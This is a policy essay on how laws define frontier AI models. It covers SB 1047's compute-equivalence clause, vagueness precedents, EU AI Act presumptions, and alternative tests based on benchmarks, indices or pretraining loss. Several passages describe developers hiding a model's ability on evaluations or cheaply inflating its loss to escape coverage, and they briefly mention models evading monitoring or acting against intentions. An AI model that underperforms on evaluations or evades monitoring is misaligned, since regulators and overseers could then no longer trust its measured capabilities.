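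For the spring version, the answer depends on the year. In late 2025, the smallest run with a 10 percent chance of equalling the reference model would use about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $14 million at 2024 prices. Few startups spend that much on a single training run, so the defenders would have been mostly right. By the end of 2026, with methods 6.3 times as efficient as in late 2024, the smallest such run would use about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP and cost $4.6 million at the same prices. If the price of computing had also halved, the run would cost $2.3 million. A moderately well-funded startup could afford that, and would have needed a forecast, and probably a lawyer, to find out whether it was covered.

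Some of those startups, though unsure whether their models were covered, could have used the exemption if a stronger model already had one. They would then have needed only a benchmark comparison and a certification. If no developer of a comparable model could rule out hazardous capabilities, the startup would have had to do so itself or adopt the safeguards, as the bill's sponsors intended for a model that might be dangerous.

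After the clause was removed, critics still predicted that the bill would cover smaller developers. In Techdirt's *SB 1047*, the law professor Jess Miers argued that better hardware could take them past the final text's threshold within five to ten years, and that companies might scale down their models to avoid it. In the first argument, she overlooks the cost condition, which cheaper computing would have made harder to meet. Companies did have an incentive to scale down, and it was stronger than under the spring version, because they could avoid coverage by staying just under a fixed number.

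MultiState expected the June amendment to make clear that the bill would not apply to smaller models. The amendment would have done this for the company in the worked example, whose budget of 4 × 10^25 FLOP is below 10^26, so the company would not have needed to forecast any scores.

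## How would courts and regulators handle the uncertainty?

A developer that could not tell whether SB 1047's equivalence clause covered its model might have asked a court to declare the clause too vague to enforce. No court has ruled on such a clause. None of the decisions below concerns AI, so applying them to such a clause is inference unless attributed to a named source.

### When is a law too vague?

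The US Constitution forbids the government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Under this guarantee, a law is void if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please.

Judges apply the rule less strictly to business regulation. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). An Illinois village required shops to buy a $150 licence before selling anything "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. Flipside, a shop that sold records, pipes and rolling papers, asked the village attorney which goods this covered. He gave an imprecise answer, advising the owner to clear one section of the shop "for his protection", and Flipside sued.

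The Court upheld the licensing rule, reasoning that economic regulation often covers a narrower subject, that businesses plan ahead and so should read the law first, and that they may be able to ask officials what a rule means. The Court also tolerates more imprecision when the penalties are civil, or when a law punishes only people who acted knowingly.

Much of this reasoning fits SB 1047. The bill regulated one activity, most of the companies concerned had lawyers and technical staff, and the penalties for a mistake about coverage were civil. But developers had no way to get a ruling on their models, whereas the village had a procedure for requesting an official interpretation. The penalties were also much larger than the village's fines of up to $500 a day. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* describes the Court's categories as blunt, and they put a civil penalty of 30 percent of a model's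 development cost in the same category as a small one.

A developer could have challenged the whole clause or only its application to one model. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a company challenging a whole law has to show that the law is vague in every application. The equivalence clause had some clear applications. A run just below 10^26 FLOP in late 2026, by a developer that had kept up with better methods, would almost certainly have matched the reference model. An ordinary run of 10^24 FLOP in 2025 would almost certainly not have matched it.

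In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015), however, the majority denied that a few clear applications can save a vague law. It noted that the Court had once struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, although charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would obviously be unreasonable. *Johnson* did not overrule *Hoffman Estates*, so each side could have cited one of the two decisions.

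A developer just below the threshold would probably have done better to argue that the clause was too vague as applied to its own model. According to a paper from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, courts usually assess vagueness this way, and the bar is high. Courts are also supposed to read a law narrowly if that removes the vagueness, and *Vagueness Avoidance*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, notes that in most such cases they need not strike the law down. For example, a judge could have interpreted the reference model as a competently trained model just over the threshold and enforced the clause on that basis.

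### An imagined crime and an imagined price

*Johnson* is the developer's best recent precedent. A federal law raised the sentence for a felon caught with a gun from at most 10 years to at least 15 if he had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. It defined violent felonies as crimes such as burglary and arson, plus any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and decide whether that case was risky enough, without considering what the defendant had done.

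Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, found that two uncertainties together made this clause void. Nobody knew how to identify the ordinary case of a crime, or how much risk was enough. In the ordinary attempted burglary, for example, the homeowner might chase the burglar and start a fight, or might shout from a window and scare him off. Scalia accepted that each uncertainty might have been tolerable alone. The Court had already applied the clause in four cases without finding a test that worked in general.

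The equivalence clause has the same two weaknesses. Someone has to imagine the reference model, and the plausible readings set very different standards. The clause also doesn't state how close a model must be to count as "similar". In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court found the same combination in a clause used in immigration law and struck that down too. Deportation is formally a civil matter, so the Court's reasoning reaches beyond criminal sentences, although deportation is much harsher than a fine. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* lists a third decision in this series, *United States v. Davis*.

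The state could have replied that Scalia did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to a person's real conduct. The developer's model and its training compute are real, and only the model it is compared with is hypothetical. Researchers can also narrow down how that model would score by testing models on either side of the threshold or, at great expense, by training a replica, whereas no experiment can produce an ordinary burglary.

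*Johnson* relies partly on *International Harvester Co. v. Kentucky* (1914), a business case that is closer to the equivalence clause. Kentucky let companies combine to control prices unless the resulting price was above or below a product's "real value". The state's highest court defined real value as the market value "under fair competition, and under normal market conditions". Kentucky then fined a maker of harvesting machines for charging too much.

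The company had raised prices by 10 to 15 percent. It presented evidence that the cost of materials had risen by 20 to 25 percent and the cost of labour by 27.5 percent. The state courts answered that the combination had saved the company more than these increases had cost it. To obey the law, the company would have had to know what its machines would have sold for without the combination. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, called that a price "in an imaginary world" and reversed the judgments.

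The Court's decision to strike down Kentucky's law weakens the argument that judges are always lenient toward economic regulation. It also shows that a narrower reading may not save a law, because the Court struck down Kentucky's law as the state court had already interpreted it. A developer could have argued that SB 1047 likewise required it to predict the result of a training run nobody had carried out, using methods that its rivals kept secret.

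A competitive price depends on what a whole community would want under different conditions, which keep changing, while the reference model depends on a stated amount of compute and the training methods of one year. Those methods are uncertain mainly because companies keep them secret and because "competent" training has no agreed definition. Developers have also forecast the scores of their own larger models with some success, whereas Holmes thought "no human ingenuity" could work out the price. Kentucky's case was also criminal, although the punishment was only a fine.

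### A drug similar to a listed one

The state would have preferred *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided eight days before *Johnson*. The case concerned a federal law on drugs that resemble banned ones. One part of the law's definition of such drugs covers those with a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug. Another covers those with effects on the nervous system "substantially similar to or greater than" those of a listed drug, which is very close to SB 1047's "similar or greater performance".

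Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine and methamphetamine, to a video shop in Virginia. Some of his labels said the contents were not for human consumption. The trial judge told the jury that prosecutors only had to prove he knowingly distributed a substance with such effects and intended people to consume it, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough. Prosecutors had to prove either that he knew federal drug law controlled the substance, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it similar to a listed drug.

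The case, which is sometimes cited as upholding the similarity test, did so only indirectly. McFadden had raised vagueness as a reason to require still more knowledge. The Court answered that the statute was unambiguous, and that a knowledge requirement reduces concerns about vagueness anyway. It then sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the faulty instruction had made any difference. The similarity test remained in force in a criminal law, but the Court did not examine in detail how much similarity the test requires.

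SB 1047 had no such knowledge requirement for coverage. Also, a drug seller can know that a substance has the same effects as cocaine, but before training, a developer can only predict how its model will perform.

Chief Justice John Roberts made the related point in a separate opinion that someone can know exactly what a substance is without knowing its legal status. His example was two cough suppressants that people also take as recreational drugs, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone. The law controls only hydrocodone. A developer could likewise know everything about its own model and not know whether it is covered, because the answer also depends on another model.

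The reference substance in a drug case exists, so chemists can compare the new substance with it, but this doesn't settle every argument. The NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, argued in a brief in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) that scientists had no agreed way to judge structural similarity and that courts used markedly different tests. The association was on McFadden's side, but its complaint would apply at least as strongly to language models, because their ranking can depend on the choice of benchmark.

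The equivalence clause is structured like the drug law, since both compare a real thing with a standard and cover anything similar or stronger. But the clause's standard is hypothetical, like the imagined crime and the imagined price. In May 2024, when no developer was known to have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, the clause resembled the Kentucky case quite closely. By late 2026, the drug case had become the better comparison because experts could test Grok 3 and several other large models, even though none was exactly the reference model.

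I think a court would have upheld the clause as a whole, because the test for business regulation is lenient and some cases were clear. A penalty on a developer just below the threshold would have been much harder to defend, especially if the state had never explained which reference model it meant.

### What "reasonably be expected" adds

Because the clause depended on what "could reasonably be expected", a court would probably have judged the developer's reasoning at the time rather than the finished model's scores. High scores might have been evidence that the forecast was careless, but they would not have proved it.

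This protects a careful developer whose model turns out more capable than expected, but it protects less than a knowledge requirement does, because an honest developer can still be unreasonable. It also does little to limit the state's discretion, since the Attorney General could have interpreted the reference model strictly for one company and leniently for another.

Both sides would probably have relied on expert witnesses. The state's expert might have fit a curve that predicted a match, and the developer's expert might have fit a different curve to the same data and predicted no match. The judge would then have had to decide which forecast was reasonable, and both might have been. Documents from before the training run would have been important evidence, including the results of smaller runs, the developer's estimate of its own efficiency, and its reasons for choosing a particular reference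 model. A developer with no written forecast would have found it hard to show that it had reasoned carefully.

Judges routinely decide what is reasonable in negligence cases. Holmes distinguished such cases from the Kentucky law because a large body of past decisions and familiar practice helps people avoid liability. Benchmark forecasting has no past decisions and only a few years of practice, so the first few defendants would have learned the standard from their own trials.

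In a civil case, the state normally has to prove that its account is more likely than not. Here, it would have had to prove that one could reasonably have expected a match, not that a match was likely. In the earlier example, the evidence gave the company's model a 37 percent chance of equalling the reference model. On that evidence, the state might have won or lost, depending on how the court read "could".

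### Could an agency publish a yearly figure?

Most of this doubt would disappear if an agency published each year how much compute it takes to match the reference model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Institute for Law & AI paper, applies recent US case law to this idea. It considers a federal statute that uses the wording of the May 2024 clause but doesn't explicitly authorize any agency to set the figure, and concludes that a developer could challenge the agency's figure in court.

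Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now follow an agency's reading only as far as it persuades them, unless Congress has given the agency authority to define the term.

The paper illustrates the change with an energy law that covers "small electric motors". In 2010, the Department of Energy defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. A court upheld the definition because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today, a court might decide for itself which definition fits the statute better.

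An agency that sets a yearly compute figure could still argue that the statute implicitly authorizes it to do so. According to the paper, such arguments will probably succeed less often than before, and agencies may regulate more cautiously to avoid lawsuits. But a judge has no independent way to work out how much compute matches a 2024 model, so a careful, well-documented figure might well persuade the court if it were challenged.

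*Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies, but SB 1047 was a state bill, and California's courts have their own rules on how much weight to give an agency's reading of a law. The bill also provided for official guidance on coverage, which gave the state more to rely on than the agency in the paper's example has, although guidance may not bind developers as a regulation would.

Congress could answer the objection from *Loper Bright* by giving an agency explicit authority to set the figure, but that authority might be too narrow. An agency allowed to change only the amount of compute could not start measuring something else after a technical breakthrough. Very broad authority could be challenged under the major questions doctrine, by which courts want a clear statement from Congress before they let an agency decide a matter of great economic or political significance. In the paper's example,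 an agency uses a compute threshold for ten years and then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of efficient model. A court might reject the change even though the statute told the agency to update its definition.

Slow rulemaking is another difficulty. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023), also from the Institute for Law & AI, cites estimates that a federal rule takes from six months to more than four years. The average is about 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If training efficiency doubles every nine months, the compute needed to match a fixed standard falls by a factor of 4 in 1.5 years and about 25 in 3.5 years. A compute figure based on data from the start of the process could be badly out of date by the time the rule took effect.

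Minor updates may take less time, and Congress can shorten the procedure. Agencies can also skip public comment for good cause. In a 1992 case that Van Arsdale and Frazier cite, an agency had set weekly limits on the volume of farm produce without public comment for decades, because it could not predict markets and weather more than a month ahead. An AI agency would find this argument harder to make for a yearly figure, since a year leaves time for at least a short comment period.

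### The comparison with generic drugs

Van Arsdale and Frazier also suggest generic drugs as a model for comparative definitions of frontier AI. A generic drug qualifies for a less rigorous review if its maker shows the FDA that it is similar enough to an approved drug. Regulators are therefore used to basing legal treatment on similarity to something else.

A laboratory can, however, analyse the approved drug and test it alongside the generic. Under an equivalence clause, there may be no reference model to test, and if someone trained one, experts could still dispute whether the developer had done so competently.

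Generic drug manufacturers and AI developers also have opposite incentives. A generic manufacturer benefits from showing similarity, so it pays for good tests and submits the results. A developer near the threshold benefits if its model looks different from the reference or if the tests are inconclusive. SB 1047's exemption for models weaker than one that already qualified was closer to generic approval, because the developer benefited from making the comparison.

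### Who has to prove what in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the provider bears the burden of rebutting that presumption. The law firm DLA Piper points out that this can be difficult, because the provider may have to show that various abilities have not emerged and will not emerge. It adds that the criteria are qualitative and leave the European Commission broad discretion.

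No presumption applies below 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission would need its own grounds for designating a smaller model. An uncertain forecast therefore helps a provider whose model is below the threshold and hurts one whose model is above it.

A provider's duties continue while it contests the classification, because they begin as soon as the model meets the legal condition, before any decision by the Commission. Suspending the duties during an objection would also let any provider delay them by filing a weak objection, perhaps until after its model had reached the market. The disadvantage is that a provider with a good case has to comply until the Commission agrees.

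Under SB 1047, by contrast, the state would have had to sue and prove that the model was covered, so the developer would have won if the evidence were evenly balanced.

Under EU law, people should also be able to know their obligations in advance, a principle called legal certainty. The Commission's consultation paper on its guidelines (copy from the digital policy group Open Future, 2025) quotes a recital of the AI Act that calls for a clear definition of general-purpose models for this reason. According to *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a note from the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the EU's AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" to provide reliable criteria for identifying general-purpose models. The Commission still accepts benchmark forecasts from providers contesting the presumption that their models have high-impact capabilities.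 Benchmarks can provide useful evidence about a particular model even if they are too unreliable for classifying models in general, so these positions are compatible.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* objects to a "lack of legal certainty today in relying fully on benchmarks", because models saturate benchmarks, new benchmarks keep replacing old ones, and nobody has standardized their use. Microsoft's German subsidiary wrote the paper and sent it to the German economy ministry in June 2025, according to *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register.

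Microsoft accepted compute as a proxy for now, but wanted the threshold raised to 10^26 FLOP and a capability test added as an "optional alternative". If providers decided whether to use the test, they could use benchmarks to escape the duties, but a regulator could not use them to impose the duties on an efficient model below the threshold.

By contrast, the Business Software Alliance, a software industry association, warned that the compute threshold creates legal uncertainty and may misidentify which companies the law covers (BSA, 2025). It pointed to the AI Office's admission that the approach would need updating. This objection is weaker than the uncertainty objection to a benchmark test, because a provider can compare its compute with the current threshold even if the threshold may change, but it may not know what a benchmark test currently requires.

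Microsoft's paper also describes a comparison in a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A company that modifies a model with systemic risk could avoid repeating the safety work if the new version scored no higher than the original on leading benchmarks of general capability, within a negligible margin of error. The modification also had to be one that "could not reasonably be expected to increase general capabilities". SB 1047 uses nearly the same phrase, but here both models exist, so a tester can check the expectation against their scores.

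Microsoft asked that a modified model be required to score at or below the original in only a majority of relevant benchmark categories, and suggested six categories. Under that rule, a modified model could be stronger than the original in two of them, such as software engineering and autonomous tool use, and still count as no more capable.

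## What wording would make the comparison easier to apply?

Much of the doubt about SB 1047's equivalence clause arises because the legislature didn't specify which reference model it meant, who would test the models and how, or how close a score had to be. Other wordings specify some of these details. The table compares seven alternative wordings on four questions.

| Wording | Can a developer apply it before training? | Will two experts agree? | How could a developer game it? | Does it cover capable models trained with less compute? |
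|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named model with frozen scores | Yes, by forecasting its own scores | Mostly, once they test the model | By hiding ability in tests | Yes |
| Official benchmarks with cut-off scores | Yes, by forecasting its own scores | Yes, once they test the model | By neglecting a listed skill | Yes |
| Composite index with a margin | Yes, by forecasting its own score | Yes, except near the cut-off | By hiding ability across many tests | Yes |
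| Limit on pretraining loss | Yes, fairly reliably | Only with a shared test text | Very cheaply, unless auditors check | Only if the savings come from pretraining |
| Best models on record | Only by forecasting rivals' models too | Only if the law sets a margin | By timing the release of results | Only near the frontier |
| Presumption with an advance ruling | Yes | The ruling settles it | By lowering its forecast | Yes, above any minimum compute |
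| Compute, cost or revenue alone | Yes | Nearly always | By staying just under the number | No, unless a large company trains them |

### A named model with frozen scores

The simplest fix is to replace the hypothetical model with a real one. A statute could name GPT-4.5, for example, and list its scores on several benchmarks in a schedule. It would then not matter whether OpenAI trained the model with 6 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer would have to forecast only its own model's scores, which in the earlier example cuts the typical error from 6.3 to 2 points.

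A fixed standard also makes saturated benchmarks less of a problem. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores, presumably because they had stopped improving. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93. MMLU is therefore useless for ranking the models of 2026, but it could still show whether a model meets a fixed standard set by statute, since a much stronger model will score near the ceiling and plainly qualify. The benchmark has to be sensitive only near the standard, though the law must require somebody to keep running it after companies stop.

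The schedule would also have to record the prompts, tools and reasoning settings used for each score. If the reference were an open-weight model, anyone could repeat the tests later under new conditions. Llama 3.1 405B is the obvious candidate from 2024, but Meta trained it with well under half the threshold compute, so naming it would set a lower standard than the original clause.

### A list of benchmarks with cut-off scores

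An agency could drop the reference model and publish a list of tests with a cut-off for each. Such a list would be easy to read, but a cut-off can look more meaningful than it is. A cut-off of 88 percent on MMLU would have separated GPT-4o, at 88.7, from GPT-4, at 86.4, even though that 2.3-point gap is much smaller than the share of MMLU questions that are faulty.

The rule for combining the results also affects how developers behave. If a model has to reach every cut-off, a developer can avoid coverage by neglecting one skill, such as by leaving competition mathematics out of post-training. If one cut-off is enough, the law covers a model that is good only at mathematics. Requiring four out of six would be a reasonable compromise, although a developer could still avoid coverage by neglecting three.

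### A composite index with a stated margin

With an index, neglecting one skill lowers the overall score only slightly. But the law has to specify a dated version of the index, a cut-off and a way to treat measurement error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a best-estimate score of 153.99, with a range of 151.54 to 158.38. With a cut-off of 155, the model would be covered if the law used the upper end of the range, but not if it used the best estimate or the lower end.

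The best estimate is the fairest choice because it doesn't systematically favour either side when the testing is poor. The result is still close to random for models near the cut-off, so the law should require further tests whenever the estimate's range includes the cut-off.

Lewis compares the index to IQ because equal steps on either scale may not be equal gains in ability. This matters little for a fixed cut-off, since the law applies the margin at only one point on the scale. It matters more for a moving standard such as "within 5 points of the best model", because 5 points may represent a different gap in ability each year.

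### The argument over pretraining loss

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed whether to base limits on loss. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers' many methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He therefore wanted developers to track how well their models predict text by measuring perplexity, which is pretraining loss on a different scale.

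Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that they would need better monitoring tools, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. They would also agree on common tests and on ways to check each other's safety claims. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

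His proposal was about when developers should hold back, but a legislature could use the same measure to define which models a law covers. The law could apply to any model whose pretraining loss falls to a stated figure. Developers can forecast their models' loss fairly well and measure it before post-training begins. Unlike a count of operations, loss also reflects better data and architecture. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thought perplexity was much better than compute alone for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

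Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki acknowledged four difficulties: companies' losses are hard to compare, loss is only distantly related to the evaluations people act on, it doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues, who work at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test text.

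Even on a shared text, the loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this effect. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens, with an average loss of 2.0 per token, and another's splits it into 200 tokens, with an average loss of 2.5. The total loss is 500 in both cases, or 0.5 per character, so the two models predict the passage equally well.

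Kaplan replied on 4 December. He called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution", published Anthropic's own loss curve and described loss as an excellent research tool. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, which 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) summarises.

One drawback of using loss is that it doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. As a limit on loss tightened, it would stop GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. OpenAI's loss figures support this objection, which applies equally to an equivalence clause.

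Kaplan also argued that developers could manipulate the measure at almost no cost, by changing the training in a way that worsens the loss without making the model worse. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that appears in the test text.

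A subtler version would also work. Suppose a developer trains its model to give one token in 500 a millionth of its proper probability. This raises the average loss by ln(1,000,000) / 500, or about 0.028, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4.5 and o3. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to recover abilities the developer had hidden. They expect auditors to notice obvious cases but admit some would be unclear. A developer might have good reasons to change its tokenizer or to train for something other than predicting the next token.

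Kaplan's remaining objection was that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may make models more likely to act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model earns rewards, and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is plausible, but outsiders have less evidence to check it against than they have for the capability scores.

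As Lorica notes, Anthropic also warned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share this worry and say that unused methods could leak to competitors, or that a company could catch up very quickly once the limit was relaxed. They still favour a loss limit as one part of a larger scheme.

Faisal summarised Kaplan's reply as saying that the limit would not work, which is harsher than Kaplan's wording. The two scientists' views were closer than Faisal made them sound, since Pachocki had proposed other measurements alongside loss and had acknowledged that loss doesn't capture the effects of later training. Kaplan wanted developers to also track a capability score taken after all training, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He proposed placing outside auditors inside the companies to verify the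 results.

In an equivalence clause, loss works better as a trigger for full tests of the finished model than as an exemption from them. An unusually low loss is a good reason to test, but a model with a high loss may still have gained a lot of capability from post-training, or the developer may have inflated the figure.

### Comparison with the best models on record

The EU's reference to "the most advanced models" is another way to avoid the hypothetical model, and it sets a standard that rises without anyone amending the law. Maldonado supports this approach in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, arguing that exceptional duties should apply only to a small number of models. She cites an Epoch AI projection that over 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

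But under a moving standard, the law can stop covering a model quickly. If the law covers models within 8 index points of the best one, and the best score rises by 14 points a year, the leading model drops out after about seven months, even though it is as capable as before. Society may have better defences by then, but seven months is a short time to build them. The law could keep a model covered once it has qualified, although that would widen the scope, which Maldonado wants to keep small.

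Developers would also have to predict their rivals' progress, because the best score would rise by about 7 points during a six-month training run. The law could remove the need for prediction by using the best score on the day training starts, but it would still have to define "on record". 机器之心 describes three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that the company has not released, and the November model scores well above its best public one. If only published results count, a company can raise the standard, and perhaps exempt its own older models, by choosing when to publish.

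### A presumption with an advance ruling

SB 1047 offered no advance ruling, and the EU's procedure does not suspend a provider's duties. A law could let a developer file its forecast before training and require an agency to answer within, say, 30 days. A favourable answer would protect the developer from penalties as long as its filing was accurate and it kept to the plan.

*Scoping and Definitions Comments* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), written for California's working group on frontier models, lists the main choices in designing such exemptions. The developer, a third party or the regulator can decide whether a model is exempt. The exemption can be permanent or temporary, follow a formula or a judgement, and take effect automatically or after review. The paper's examples are models already in use, such as one that has not contributed to a particular risk after months of deployment. Before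 training, a temporary exemption decided by formula seems most suitable, because the evidence is limited and will soon improve.

The formula could replace "could reasonably be expected" with a probability. In the earlier example, the developer's model had a 37 percent chance of equalling the reference model. It would be covered if the law required at least a 25 percent chance, but not if it required more than 50 percent. Experts could still disagree about the 37 percent estimate, but they would no longer have to argue about what probability "could" implies.

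### Leaving out the equivalence test

Many American legislators have concluded that the comparison isn't worth the trouble. Maldonado reports that New York's March 2026 amendments replaced the RAISE Act's provision on distilled models and its $100 million cost floor with California's language. Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, have similar definitions.

Arnold and Bernardo argue for simple numbers. They concede that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour is no less arbitrary than one of 66, but governments need limits anyway. Most training runs are far enough from the threshold that a developer will know whether a compute rule applies. Arnold and Bernardo also prefer compute thresholds to tests based on the developer's size, because compute tracks a model's capabilities more closely.

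They wrote in April 2025, and developments since then have weakened the argument about capability more than the one about clarity. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below a plain threshold of 10^26 FLOP, many by a wide margin.

A company-level test would solve part of this problem. If a law covered every general-purpose model from companies with revenue above $500 million, a developer could check its accounts before training to see whether the law applied, and efficient models from the largest companies would be covered. But the law would also cover those companies' minor models and exclude models from a startup with an excellent method. A cost test, like the one in SB 1047's final text, covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper.

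### Letting an agency update the definition

Any fixed number will go out of date, so it matters who can change it. Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They add that the final SB 1047 had no provision for updates except for inflation, but they overlook the state agency's power to reset the bill's compute figures from 2027.

Their proposals address the fear that an agency might surprise companies or extend its own powers. The law would schedule regular reviews, specify the data the agency must consider, and require notice and public comment. A purpose clause would limit which models a new definition could cover, for example to those that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk. The clause would also help the agency show a court that the new definition is within its authority.

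Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that a federal agency needs the power to adjust which models and developers are covered. SB 53 provides only for annual recommendations. The group thinks recommendations may be enough in California, whose legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, but not in Congress, where an update can take years even when most people agree on it. Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current.

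The agency would also need to know what it is trying to hold constant. Heim and Koessler point out that it is not obvious whether a compute threshold should move up or down. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. Evidence that models above the threshold pose little risk is a reason to raise it, as is growth in the number of smaller companies that can afford to cross it. An instruction to "keep the threshold up to date" would leave the agency to decide what to hold constant.

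### A sample clause

The following invented clause combines a named model, an index, an advance ruling and a minimum amount of compute. It would supplement a plain test that covers every model above 10^26 FLOP.

> (a) This section applies to any general-purpose model that a developer trains with more than 10^25 and at most 10^26 operations, including post-training.
>
> (b) The reference model is GPT-4.5. Its score is 137.6 in the September 2026 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the agency shall preserve with all benchmark difficulties and slopes unchanged.
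>
> (c) A model is covered if its score in that version is at least 134.6, which is 3 points below the reference score.
>
> (d) At least 30 days before training, the developer shall file its planned compute, its forecast score and the evidence for the forecast. If the forecast is below 134.6 and the agency does not object within 30 days, the model is not covered until paragraph (e) applies. Otherwise it is covered from the start of training.
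>
> (e) Within 30 days after training ends, and before any use except testing, an independent evaluator shall test the model on at least twelve benchmarks that the agency selects from the preserved version. The evaluator shall switch off safeguards that block answers, use the tools listed in the schedule, and count the best score at any reasoning setting.
>
> (f) The best estimate from these tests replaces the forecast. If its 90 percent range includes 134.6, the evaluator shall run further tests before the agency decides.

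Two experts would usually agree under this clause once they had the test results, but before training they would have to rely on a forecast. Suppose a developer honestly forecasts a score of 133, and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The cut-off is 0.8 standard deviations above the forecast, so about 21 percent of such models would reach it. Those models would go through training without the required safeguards and become covered afterwards. The agency could object more often, but then more developers would have to protect models that turn out to be weak.

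Choosing GPT-4.5 is also a policy decision, and no measurement can show that this model is exactly what a competent developer would have built with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Choosing Grok 3 instead would raise the cut-off by 1.5 points. Paragraph (b) also fixes a single value within GPT-4.5's published range.

The test conditions are deliberately unequal. GPT-4.5 does not reason at length before answering, while the new model is tested at its best reasoning setting. This makes sense if the law is meant to cover what a model can do in use, but a developer could fairly object that the clause then measures more than the quality of the model's training.

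A developer could still train its model to do badly on the public benchmarks in the index. Letting the agency choose among the benchmarks makes this harder, but the clause does not authorise the evaluator to train the model further to look for hidden abilities. It also doesn't specify who must file when several companies train the same model in turn, or whether the teacher model's compute counts towards a distilled model's total.

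The minimum of 10^25 FLOP spares small developers the paperwork, but it will soon exclude efficient models. In the earlier example, a typical developer needs about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 to match a typical 2024 model trained at the threshold. If efficiency keeps doubling every nine months, that figure falls below the minimum about six months later. The agency would need authority to lower the minimum, and any model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP before it did so would be exempt, even if it were more capable than the 2024 model.
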